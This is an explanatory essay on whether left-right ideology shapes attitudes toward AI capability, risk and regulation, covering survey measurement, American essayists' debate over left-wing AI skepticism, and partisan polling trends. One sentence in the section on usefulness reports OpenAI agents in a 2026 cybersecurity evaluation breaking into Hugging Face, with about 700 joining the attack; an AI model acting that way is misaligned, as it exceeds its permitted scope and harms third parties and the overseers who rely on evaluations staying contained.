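# How attitudes toward AI capability and risk line up with political ideology across countries

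## What is the claim about left, right and AI, and how could it be tested?

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks which normally need human intelligence, such as writing a report, diagnosing an illness or driving a car. Researchers have asked the public about it for more than a decade. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. About 28% covered the United States, 8% China and under 6% India. Age, education and income partly explain who welcomes AI and who fears it, and political ideology may explain some of the rest. Roughly, the left wants more economic equality and a larger role for the state in achieving it, while the right puts more trust in markets, tradition or both.

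American commentators say that the left doubts AI can do much and that the right is optimistic about it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes this case against left-wing American writers and magazines. In its strong form, the claim applies to everyone in any country with a left and a right. People on the left would think AI is much less capable than its makers say, while people on the right would be techno-optimists, who expect new technology to make life better on balance.

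That is a stronger claim than Transformer makes. A weaker version could cover only intellectuals rather than voters, or only the United States. It could also leave out ability and say only that the left likes AI less than the right does, worries more about it, or wants stricter rules. These versions need different evidence. A poll in which Democrats worry more than Republicans supports the version about worry, but it doesn't show whether Democrats think the technology works.

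### Four attitudes that polls blur

A *capability belief* is what a person thinks AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do, whether or not the person welcomes it. *Capability skepticism* is the belief that AI is much less capable than its makers say, or will remain so. An *AI evaluation* is a person's overall judgment of whether AI is good or bad for people or society. *Risk perception* is how likely and serious a person thinks AI's harms are, from job loss to human extinction. A *policy preference* is what a person wants governments or companies to do about AI.

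Biały and colleagues found that researchers have used "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. Measurement is improving, and *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes a move from single questions about approval toward separate measures of concern about bias, misinformation and the loss of human decision-making.

The four attitudes need separate questions because they do not always move together. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative. The gap was much wider on policy, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thinking the government had done too little to regulate AI. When the center asked about medical research in the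 spring, 57% of each party expected AI to help.

People who doubt AI do not always want it regulated. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) found that American conservatives in 2021 saw less benefit in AI than liberals did and were less willing to see it used, but were also less willing to have the government regulate it. Groups that see similar benefits in AI can also differ in how much it concerns them. In *BSA 42*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked about both benefits and concerns for eight uses of AI. Mental health chatbots looked beneficial to 36% of people with left-wing views and 35% of people with right-wing views, but 68% of the left-wing group were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right-wing group.

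Questions about capability are rarer. Biały and colleagues noted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work, was almost absent from the empirical studies they read. YouGov's July 2026 poll, *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, is an exception. It found that 33% of Americans said AI thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate AI above most of the public figures on YouGov's list, which fits the claim about left and right. But Democrats were more likely to rate it above Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk. Some of these answers therefore measure what people think of the person named, and only a plainer question about what AI can do would measure beliefs about capability alone.

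*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany to rate a future in which AI "is ahead of humans in its abilities" separately for expectation, risk, benefit and value, on scales from negative to positive. The Chinese participants expected this future more than the Germans did (29% against 20%), saw more risk in it (7% against −27%) and less benefit (26% against 44%), but still valued it slightly more (13% against 7%). Samples this small prove little about China or Germany, but they show that asking only about risk would have given a different picture of how the two groups compare than asking only about value.

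### Two invented countries

Suppose pollsters in two countries, Norland and Veria, ask people whether they are concerned about AI. In both, 50% of the left and 40% of the right say yes. The *ideological gap*, the difference within a country between the shares of the left and right who give a certain answer, is ten points in each. Now suppose the pollsters add two questions about capability.

| Share agreeing (invented figures) | Norland, left | Norland, right | Veria, left | Veria, right |
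|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am concerned about AI" | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| "AI can already do most office work well" | 70% | 45% | 20% | 45% |
| "Companies exaggerate what AI can do" | 25% | 45% | 75% | 45% |

The left in Norland thinks AI is powerful and therefore dangerous. A union organizer there expects layoffs because the software can do the work. In Veria, the left thinks AI is shoddy and overhyped, and a union organizer expects layoffs because managers will buy software that can't do the work and dismiss people anyway. The claim that the left doubts AI's capability is therefore true only in Veria, but the first row of the table doesn't show this difference.

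The difference would matter to a government. Norland's left might well support limits on the strongest AI systems, or a treaty about them. Veria's left would rather act against false advertising, and might see talk of dangerous superhuman machines as more advertising.

Some left-wing writers see AI as powerful, while others dismiss its capabilities. In *Can we escape AI slavery?*, the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis (2026) treats AI as "one supremely powerful machine network". He says both that it is a bubble and that it is about to prove the naysayers wrong. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Transformer, calls it a "spicy autocomplete machine". Both would presumably say they were concerned about AI, so a survey question that asked only about concern would not distinguish between their views.

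American pollsters have for years relied on a question of this type, which asks whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned. These similar shares don't show that the two parties see AI alike, because equal shares can be concerned for opposite reasons, just as the same ten-point gap can have opposite causes in Norland and Veria. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came a little closer to measuring beliefs about capability by also asking whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and a slight majority said it was. But the answer depends as much on what people had expected as on what they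 now believe.

### Who counts as left?

The quickest way to find a person's left-right placement is to ask them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a five-point scale from "strong liberal" to "strong conservative", which works among Americans because they know the terms. In much of Europe, a liberal party is one that favors free markets, so a literal translation would misplace some respondents. A scale marked "left" and "right" avoids this problem, but respondents must decide for themselves what the ends mean.

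Researchers can avoid relying on the labels "left" and "right" by asking people about the economy. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked about income equality, public or private ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare. They averaged each person's answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and counted 1 to 3 as left, 4 as center and 5 to 7 as right. Sippy and colleagues also used a set of agree-or-disagree statements, but compared the most left-wing third of their British respondents with the most right-wing third.

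The choice of cut-off affects who counts as right-wing. If nearly everyone in a country wants more redistribution, fixed cut-offs can leave it with almost no right. Dividing each country's respondents into thirds makes the right the same share of every country, so someone on the "right" in one country may hold the economic views of the center in another. With either method, economic questions miss people whose conservatism is about religion, immigration or the nation. All of these measures need extra care in China, where frank answers about politics are harder to get.

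Party is a convenient measure of ideology in the United States, where most people lean toward one of two large parties, but it is hard to compare across countries. Party codes come from national lists, and Sweden's list has no equivalent of a Republican. Many parties are also left on taxes and right on immigration, or the reverse. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) excludes party codes from its single model of AI evaluation for 24 countries and territories.

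For its 2025 international survey, Pew instead sorted respondents into supporters of a governing party and everyone else, including people who named no party (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *Appendix B*). In Germany, supporters of the Social Democrats and the Greens both counted as governing-party supporters because the two parties governed together at the time. This is a sensible solution, but it doesn't separate left from right, since a German Green falls into the same category as a supporter of a conservative government elsewhere.

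A second political scale, the *libertarian-authoritarian scale*, runs from personal freedom to order and obedience, and people can fall anywhere on it whatever their economic views. Sippy and colleagues computed a net benefit score for each use of AI by subtracting concern from perceived benefit, which gives a range of −3 to +3. For driverless cars, left and right both scored −0.7, while libertarians scored −0.4 and authoritarians −0.9. A researcher using only the left-right scale would have found no political difference in attitudes toward driverless cars.

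### Four hypotheses

The *universal* hypothesis is that left-wing and right-wing values themselves shape people's views of AI. Sippy and colleagues consider it plausible because advocates usually describe AI's benefits in terms that appeal to the right, such as speed, efficiency and growth, while critics describe its dangers in terms that trouble the left, such as inequality and lost jobs. If the hypothesis is right, the ideological gap should point the same way in every country, no matter who governs, and it should appear whether ideology is measured by self-placement or by economic questions.

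The *local* hypothesis is that the gap between left and right comes from a particular country's political disputes. Voters follow an *elite cue*, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about what to think, and they have nothing to follow where leaders send no clear signal about AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares Germany and the United States on the use of AI to moderate online speech. The researchers expected partisanship to matter in the United States because Republican leaders had attacked content moderation as biased, but they expected no systematic differences for most German parties. If the local hypothesis is right, there should be a clear gap in the United States and little, no or even a reversed gap in countries whose parties have not fought over AI.

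*Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024) suggests that people may back a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power. This *governing-party* hypothesis would explain the American pattern without appealing to left-wing or right-wing values. Since April 2024, Jones has asked 11 Americans a day how far they agree with the sentence "I support further development of artificial intelligence". From December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Confidence in regulation moved in a similar way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively.

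If Jones is right, the gap between left and right should reverse when the government changes, and the left should be warmer toward AI in countries it governs. One American election cannot settle this, because the winner also embraced AI, which may be reassuring some people in his own party (Axios, 2026). A cue from Trump and his party being in power would have produced the same result. Countries governed by the left offer a better test, as do countries where power changed hands and no leader said much about AI.

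Finally, there may be *no stable pattern* at all. Flanders and Nungsari draw on the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that ordinary people's opinions are much less consistent with one another than politicians' opinions are. AI affects work, science, policing and national pride, and people may not yet have connected their views on these to a single ideology. Gaps between left and right would then be small, and their direction would change with the question, the use of AI and the year. Lundgren and Tallberg's results give this some support, since left-right position had no detectable relation to whether people wanted AI regulated or to the kind of regulation they chose. But they pooled seven countries, so the same result might appear if the pattern differed by country and opposite gaps cancelled out.

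### Samples and wording

To tell whether there is no pattern or the survey was too noisy to show one, we first need to know who answered. In a probability sample, researchers choose whom to approach at random. For British Social Attitudes, they write to random addresses across the UK and invite up to two people in each household to take part, mostly online, according to Carabat, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *BSA 43*. NatCen's *British Social Attitudes 43* (2026) reports an individual response rate of 11.6%, with 4,680 completed interviews. Until 2019 interviewers visited people at home, so the change in method may explain part of any apparent change in opinion between 2019 and later years.

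Even a good survey is less precise when it compares parties, because each party is only part of the sample. Annenberg's margin of error is about 3.5 points for all 1,320 respondents. The margin for the difference between its 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, calculated the same way, is roughly seven points. The five-point gap on AI's overall impact could therefore be due to chance, but the 22-point gap on regulation is too large for that.

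Online quota panels are cheaper and reach more countries. A company recruits volunteers and fills quotas for traits such as age, gender and education until the sample resembles the population on those traits. The sample may still differ from the population in other ways, such as comfort with technology, which is an obvious concern in a survey about AI. Some quotas are also hard to fill. Only 5.2% of Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian respondents had low education, so the survey company weighted some Indian respondents to count as more than 17 people each. Over half of the Indian sample failed a check on whether they were reading the questions, compared with 28.5% in South Africa. The main results held up when Lundgren and Tallberg kept only respondents who passed, but that much noise could easily hide a small ideological gap.

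Question wording can also affect poll results. In an NBC News poll of registered voters from early 2026, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 26% had a favorable view of AI and 46% a negative one. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* puts the favorable share of Americans at 49%. The polls sampled different groups, and they probably also differed in how much room they gave people to express no view. NBC's figures leave 28% with neither a favorable nor a negative view, while among women in Navigator's poll, 41% were favorable and 48% unfavorable, leaving only 11%. Some pollsters also have political aims. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticizes a Blue Rose Research poll for slanted questions and for the purpose stated on its last slide, which was to find the rhetoric about AI that most "increases support for Democrats".

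Measuring these attitudes is harder across languages. Flanders and Nungsari used the World Values Survey, which asks people in different countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of 40,960 respondents, 4,730 said they had not heard of AI and 1,963 said they didn't know. Morocco and Singapore recorded nobody who had not heard of AI, which may reflect the questionnaire or its translation more than public awareness. In some countries, the estimated share of people who hold any view changes by as much as 32 percentage points depending on how "don't know" answers are treated.

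Comparing the gap between left and right in each country, instead of comparing whole countries, removes some of these distortions. Chinese respondents rated every proposal in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey higher than people elsewhere did, probably because of how they tend to use rating scales. If left and right share that tendency, subtracting one side's ratings from the other's removes it. Subtraction does not help when a question means something different to each side. For example, Americans asked whether they trust "the government" to regulate AI are also partly giving their opinion of the president.

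## Where does the idea that the left doubts AI come from?

The idea that the American left doubts AI comes mostly from essayists. Dan Kagan-Kans started the current argument in early 2026 with an essay in Transformer, a newsletter about AI. He began with a post on X by Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who complained that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing the long-range future of humanity. Kagan-Kans agreed about left-wing magazines, academics and social media, but thought left-wing politicians were taking AI more seriously.

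### From autocomplete to a con

Kagan-Kans starts with how people on the left describe chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. He quotes four left-leaning American magazines, The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, whose writers make similar arguments that the program can't think or understand because it only predicts or rearranges words. Kagan-Kans calls this the autocomplete view.

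He objects that "it only predicts the next word" describes a task but leaves out what a program must learn in order to do it well. For example, a program that has to predict the last line of a worked physics problem will do better if it can do the physics. Developers now also train models to give answers people prefer and to work through problems step by step.

If chatbots are only autocomplete, the trillions of dollars invested in AI need another explanation, and many left-wing writers say it is a con. Kagan-Kans cites *The AI Con* (2025), a book by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, and Cory Doctorow, who argues that technology companies hype AI to keep investors believing in their growth. Bender says in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". The idea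 was still circulating in November, when Duran (2026) asked in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* whether talk of superintelligence was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and power.

Kagan-Kans thinks this account is muddled about jobs. Doctorow says that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with AI that works badly, which makes the technology both a threat to workers and a failure. AI can be both, as the union organizer in Veria feared, because a company may accept worse work if it is cheap enough. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who has gathered accounts from hundreds of workers, says that illustrators and copywriters have lost the most work on internal company material, where something 60% or 70% as good will do. He admits that his sample is partly self-selected, so it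 can't show how common this is.

Kagan-Kans traces the popularity of the autocomplete view to how researchers have split between universities and industry. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, told him that researchers who expect rapid progress have disproportionately moved to industry, partly because their work needs so much computing power. Those who stay in universities are therefore more doubtful on average. Peer review is also slow, so a paper may describe a model one or two generations behind the best. People on the left tend to listen to professors and distrust companies, so they mostly hear from doubters. Kagan-Kans thinks the same split has probably made industry too optimistic. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of a few observers, and he gives no figures on who moved.

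### What Bender argued

Bender worked out the theory behind the autocomplete view before ChatGPT existed. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker intends by it. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text. Its training data contains many expressions but never pairs them with intents, so they conclude that it can't learn meaning however much text it is trained on.

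They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. The octopus can pass for B in small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only repeat something B used to say in similar-looking exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no idea what to say.

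The argument combines a definition with a prediction. By definition, a program trained only on text doesn't understand it, whatever its test scores, which is why Kagan-Kans considers the claim more philosophical than empirical. The prediction is that this lack of understanding will eventually show when someone needs help with a new practical problem. It showed in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which responded "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller entered a prompt saying that a bear was chasing them and they had only sticks.

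Today's chatbots do much better on such questions. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because they limited their argument to programs trained only on text. They accepted that a program might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer code paired with tests of what the code should do, and much current training includes such information. People who conclude that language models don't work because they don't understand language go further than Bender and Koller, who wrote that what the models learn is "very useful in applications".

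The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the parrot is a program that repeats language without understanding it. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) summarizes the paper as a study of the risks of ever larger models, including environmental costs, poorly documented training data and text that misleads people. In an August 2025 interview, Bender said the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *🎯🦜* that critics still argue over the metaphor and that Bender and Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026.

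### The comparison with climate denial

Later in 2026 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made a harsher version of the charge against his own side in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He compares left-wing doubt about AI with right-wing denial of climate change, as Kagan-Kans had done more briefly. Climate deniers first said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't causing it, then that it wouldn't be so bad. In Bregman's view, AI skeptics are retreating in the same way, saying first that chatbots couldn't reason, then that no serious business used them, and then that the whole industry was a bubble.

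Bregman's main evidence comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete on its own, using estimates of how long the tasks would take a skilled person. By his account, that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. That rise contradicts a fall 2025 forecast in N+1 that AI's improvement was already slowing and would stall.

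Bregman also challenges a widely repeated finding that 95% of corporate AI pilots brought no measurable return. He says the 95% includes the 80% of companies that had never tried a pilot. Among the remaining 20%, about a quarter succeeded within six months.

The comparison with climate denial is still loose. Bregman attributes the whole retreat to "the AI skeptics" without showing that any one person went through it. Noam Chomsky, who argued in 2023 that AI is incapable of real thought, need not agree with an analyst who thinks data centers are a bad investment. Climate scientists had no product to sell, whereas many reports of AI's abilities come from companies that profit from them. METR's measurements are an exception because METR is independent. People who denied climate change usually did so to argue against regulation, while many left-wing AI skeptics want much tighter regulation of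 AI companies.

### Two replies from the left

Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, to local campaigns that have stopped data centers, and to majority support for AI laws in states such as New York, Colorado and California. The public also supported the actors and screenwriters whose 2023 strikes were partly meant to stop studios from using AI against them. Merchant gives much of the credit to left-liberal critics, and some to AI executives who keep announcing that they will automate everyone's jobs. He suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate.

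The November 2026 elections gave Merchant more evidence that the left is winning over the public. Voters used 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers to halt, suspend or ban them, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). But opposition to data centers isn't only left-wing. Edgewater, Florida, and Perry, Ohio, which both passed restrictions, are in states that Trump carried in 2024. The votes also don't refute Kagan-Kans, who was writing about what left-wing intellectuals believe AI can do. People can vote against a data center because they think AI is powerful, because they think it's worthless, or because they don't want higher electricity bills. Merchant could be right about the public while Kagan-Kans is right that many left-wing writers underestimate the technology.

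Catherine Bracy accepts parts of both arguments in *The Critics are Right*. She works at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups on AI policy in California. She says the belief that AI isn't world-shaking is widespread among people on the left who work in AI policy, research and advocacy. She thinks this belief is a political liability whether or not it is true, because AI is already changing people's lives and a movement that has called it unimportant will struggle to explain those changes or offer an alternative.

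Bracy agrees with Merchant that the left has made progress, but mostly credits the industry's bad behavior. Her larger criticism is that progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work. That problem would remain even if everyone on the left thought AI was extremely capable.

### Three different doubts

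These essays often mix three claims: that AI doesn't understand anything, that it isn't useful, and that companies oversell it. A person can believe any one of these without the others. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, similarly separates articles that call AI incompetent from those that call it a parrot and those that say it won't change the economy much.

Whether AI *understands* depends on what the word means. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Someone who uses Bender and Koller's definition can accept this result and still say that the model meant nothing by its proof. But that claim then has little bearing on what AI can do, so a pollster shouldn't count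 it as capability skepticism. It can appeal even to a conservative. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, Douthat complains that progressives dismiss AI's abilities, but he is grateful that many of them seem to do so to defend the idea that human beings are special.

The claim that AI isn't *useful* was wrong by late 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualized revenue of $45 billion in May 2026, up from $1 billion in January 2025, according to Bregman. People don't usually pay that much for something that doesn't work. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have also shown abilities nobody wanted them to use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

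Merchant, whom Kagan-Kans's critics on the left often cite, told Bateman that AI can write decent code, though people still have to check it, and that he cares more about what managers do with it. Bender is more dismissive, but she mainly criticizes text-generating software and does not deny that biologists have found protein-folding models useful. The claim that AI is unreliable and that some companies adopted it too eagerly has better support than the claim that it is useless. Bregman himself mentions Klarna, which replaced 700 customer service workers with AI and then quietly rehired people.

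*Overselling* can mean that AI can do much less than its makers say. This is capability skepticism, and METR's figures are evidence against at least the expectation that progress would soon stop. The word can also mean that AI companies are worth less than investors pay for them, which says little about capability. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion that quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million. Bregman expects some AI companies to fail, but he notes that the 19th-century railway bubbles ruined investors and still left working railways behind.

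Some companies also exaggerate what AI has done in their own offices. Merchant cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on "AI washing", in which companies claim that AI replaced workers they laid off for other reasons. An employee who sees this has good reason to think AI is oversold, whatever the best models can do.

### People who do not fit

Bernie Sanders, probably the best-known socialist in American politics, thinks AI is powerful and is alarmed by it. He has written in The Guardian that Congress discusses AI far too little given its importance and rapid progress. Bracy also cites the Democrats Chris Murphy and Pete Buttigieg, who have written about AI's effects on human dignity. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* describes a cover story in the socialist magazine Jacobin on AI and existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity.

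There are left-wing reasons for optimism, too. Kagan-Kans mentions Aaron Bastani, a British journalist whose 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* imagines machines freeing people from work. Bastani may be a poor example, since Aftermath reports that he doesn't seem to support generative AI. Goedecke makes a more practical case based on disability, noting that people with limited mobility or vision already rely on language models for voice control. He thinks some of the left would support AI if hostility to it weren't so strong there for other reasons.

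The skeptics disagree with some Democratic leaders. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), a podcast episode from November, Bender and Hanna attack top Democrats for moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" groups, which take the danger from powerful AI seriously. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) also rejects the idea that AI will go rogue and kill everyone, and accuses the industry of "doom marketing", or advertising a product's power by warning that it could end the world. But he calls the technology sophisticated and the companies that control it dangerous.

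NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes many factions rather than two sides, and the American right has several of its own. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in the Jacobin cover story, has written that slowing AI down will cause deaths that are "a form of murder". His firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation. President Trump is close to the accelerationists. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, which he renamed "Super Intelligence".

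Right-wing populists also think AI is powerful, but they see that power as a threat. Bracy says the best argument she has heard for regulating AI came from Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, in a 2025 interview with Douthat. Senator Josh Hawley gave a speech that year on the danger AI poses to working people. Bracy later attended a Future of Life Institute conference in New Orleans, where the organizers described the guests as ranging from "Bernie to Bannon". The guests agreed on a joint declaration that AI should serve people and families and that governments should check corporate power. Bannon and Andreessen could therefore agree on what AI can do while taking opposite positions on how to respond to it.

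The balance between these camps was shifting in late 2026. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026) sees a consensus forming on the right against "AI doomerism" and admits, with some embarrassment, that he agrees with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein that AI is dangerous and unreliable. Day is a senior editor at The American Conservative. Another senior editor there shares his view, but the executive director doesn't. Accelerationists, however, were struggling to raise money. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) write that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter and that groups that want more AI safety had become major funders.

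Some people on the right make an argument that resembles the left's talk of a con. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that dismiss warnings about AI as a paid campaign for left-wing or "globalist" causes, or as a trick that benefits OpenAI and Anthropic. Merchant also thinks frightening stories help these two companies, but he wants to rein them in, while the people behind these accounts want to leave AI unregulated.

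### Quoting and counting

Kagan-Kans builds his case mostly from quotations. He contrasts one passage from each of four left-wing magazines with one each from Commentary and American Affairs, and he also praises The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and ethics. The passages show that the autocomplete view exists in well-known publications, but not how often their other writers disagree with it. The choice of examples matters a lot. Kagan-Kans praises The New Yorker for considering a wide range of views on AI, while Mounk uses an essay from the same magazine, by a writer who had never used ChatGPT, as an extreme case of denial.

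The only numerical comparison in Kagan-Kans's essay concerns behavior. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 44% of Republican consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. This could mean Democrats think AI works less well, but Democratic consultants might also object to it on principle or work for organizations that restrict it. Bregman says the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using Claude and ChatGPT.

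Bracy's testimony is stronger evidence about activists, because she works with them and is criticizing her own side. It is still one person's impression, and she doesn't say how many of the groups in her coalition share the doubts she describes.

A better test would be to draw a random sample of articles about AI from left-wing and right-wing magazines, hide the magazines' names, and have several readers record whether each article describes AI as capable, useful or oversold. Researchers could do the same with social media posts and speeches in Congress. They would need to account for the date of each text, because a writer who called chatbots unreliable in 2023 had much better grounds than one who said the same in late 2026. They would also need to record claims about whether AI understands language separately, or they would count people who agree with Bender and Koller as thinking AI doesn't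 work.

Even a careful count would cover only people who write and speak in public, and voters may think differently. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress on a platform of AI regulation, told Kagan-Kans that the people who approach him worry about what AI can do rather than dismiss it. But people who seek out a candidate known for AI regulation are probably more worried about AI than other voters.

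## Do American voters fit the pattern?

Democratic voters now worry about AI more than Republican voters do, which fits the usual description of left and right. But Republicans worried more until 2025, and the few polls about AI's abilities give little sign that Democrats think the technology is weak.

### When Republicans were more worried

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) reported a series of survey experiments on uses of AI such as driving cars and diagnosing diseases. More conservative people trusted AI less with these tasks and felt less comfortable with its use, mainly because they thought it riskier. A 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had similar results.

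Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021. It counts independents who lean toward a party as supporters of that party. In both 2021 and 2023, the share who were more concerned than excited was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Tech Brew (2025).

By June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

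Both parties became more worried by roughly the same amount between 2021 and 2023, and diverged only afterward. Worry then fell nine points among Republicans and rose five points among Democrats. Most of the change in the gap therefore came from Republicans. The two shifts nearly cancelled out, so the national figure barely changed.

Pew compares whoever supports each party at the time, so some people may have switched parties instead of changing their minds about AI. Even so, Castelo and Ward's finding now looks less like a lasting feature of conservatism, because conservatives were still conservative two years later, while their party's leader had embraced AI.

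Other researchers who surveyed Americans in 2025 also found the parties close together. Eom, Mackey and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On a five-point scale, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest-risk answers. The report came out in June 2026, but the survey ran from October 7 to 16, 2025, so it can't show whether a gap opened in 2026.

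In the Wisconsin survey, 54% of Democrats supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans. Democrats were also slightly more supportive of industry-funded research (57% against 53%), so Republican dislike of federal spending may not fully explain the gap.

Clearer Thinking, which also used data from October 2025, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The University of Chicago's energy policy institute found small partisan gaps the same year. In its *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt the economy more than help it, and 30% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans expected it to hurt them personally more than help them.

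### The gap in 2026

By March 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried about AI than Republicans on at least one measure. The Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23 and asked, "How concerned are you about AI?" Forty-nine percent of Democrats said they were very concerned, compared with 42% of independents and 28% of Republicans. Most Republicans (78%) were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 89% of Democrats.

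Pew's question can't pick up this difference, because someone who is slightly more concerned than excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified. Quinnipiac also reports independents separately, which leaves each party's figures with supporters who are more committed and probably makes the parties look further apart. The jump from Pew's tie in 2025 to Quinnipiac's 21-point gap therefore overstates how quickly opinion changed.

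A new party breakdown of Pew's own question would help. When Pew asked it again from June 22 to 28, 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the results down by age, not party, and finds that concern among adults under 30 rose from 47% to 55% in a year. The national figure rose by only two points, so if Democrats became much more concerned over that year, Republicans must have become less so.

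The gap was just as wide in the fall. In the Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said that AI's risks were very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The registered-voter tables from The Economist/YouGov (2026) cover 1,401 people. As in Quinnipiac's poll, the gap was in the share giving a strong answer.

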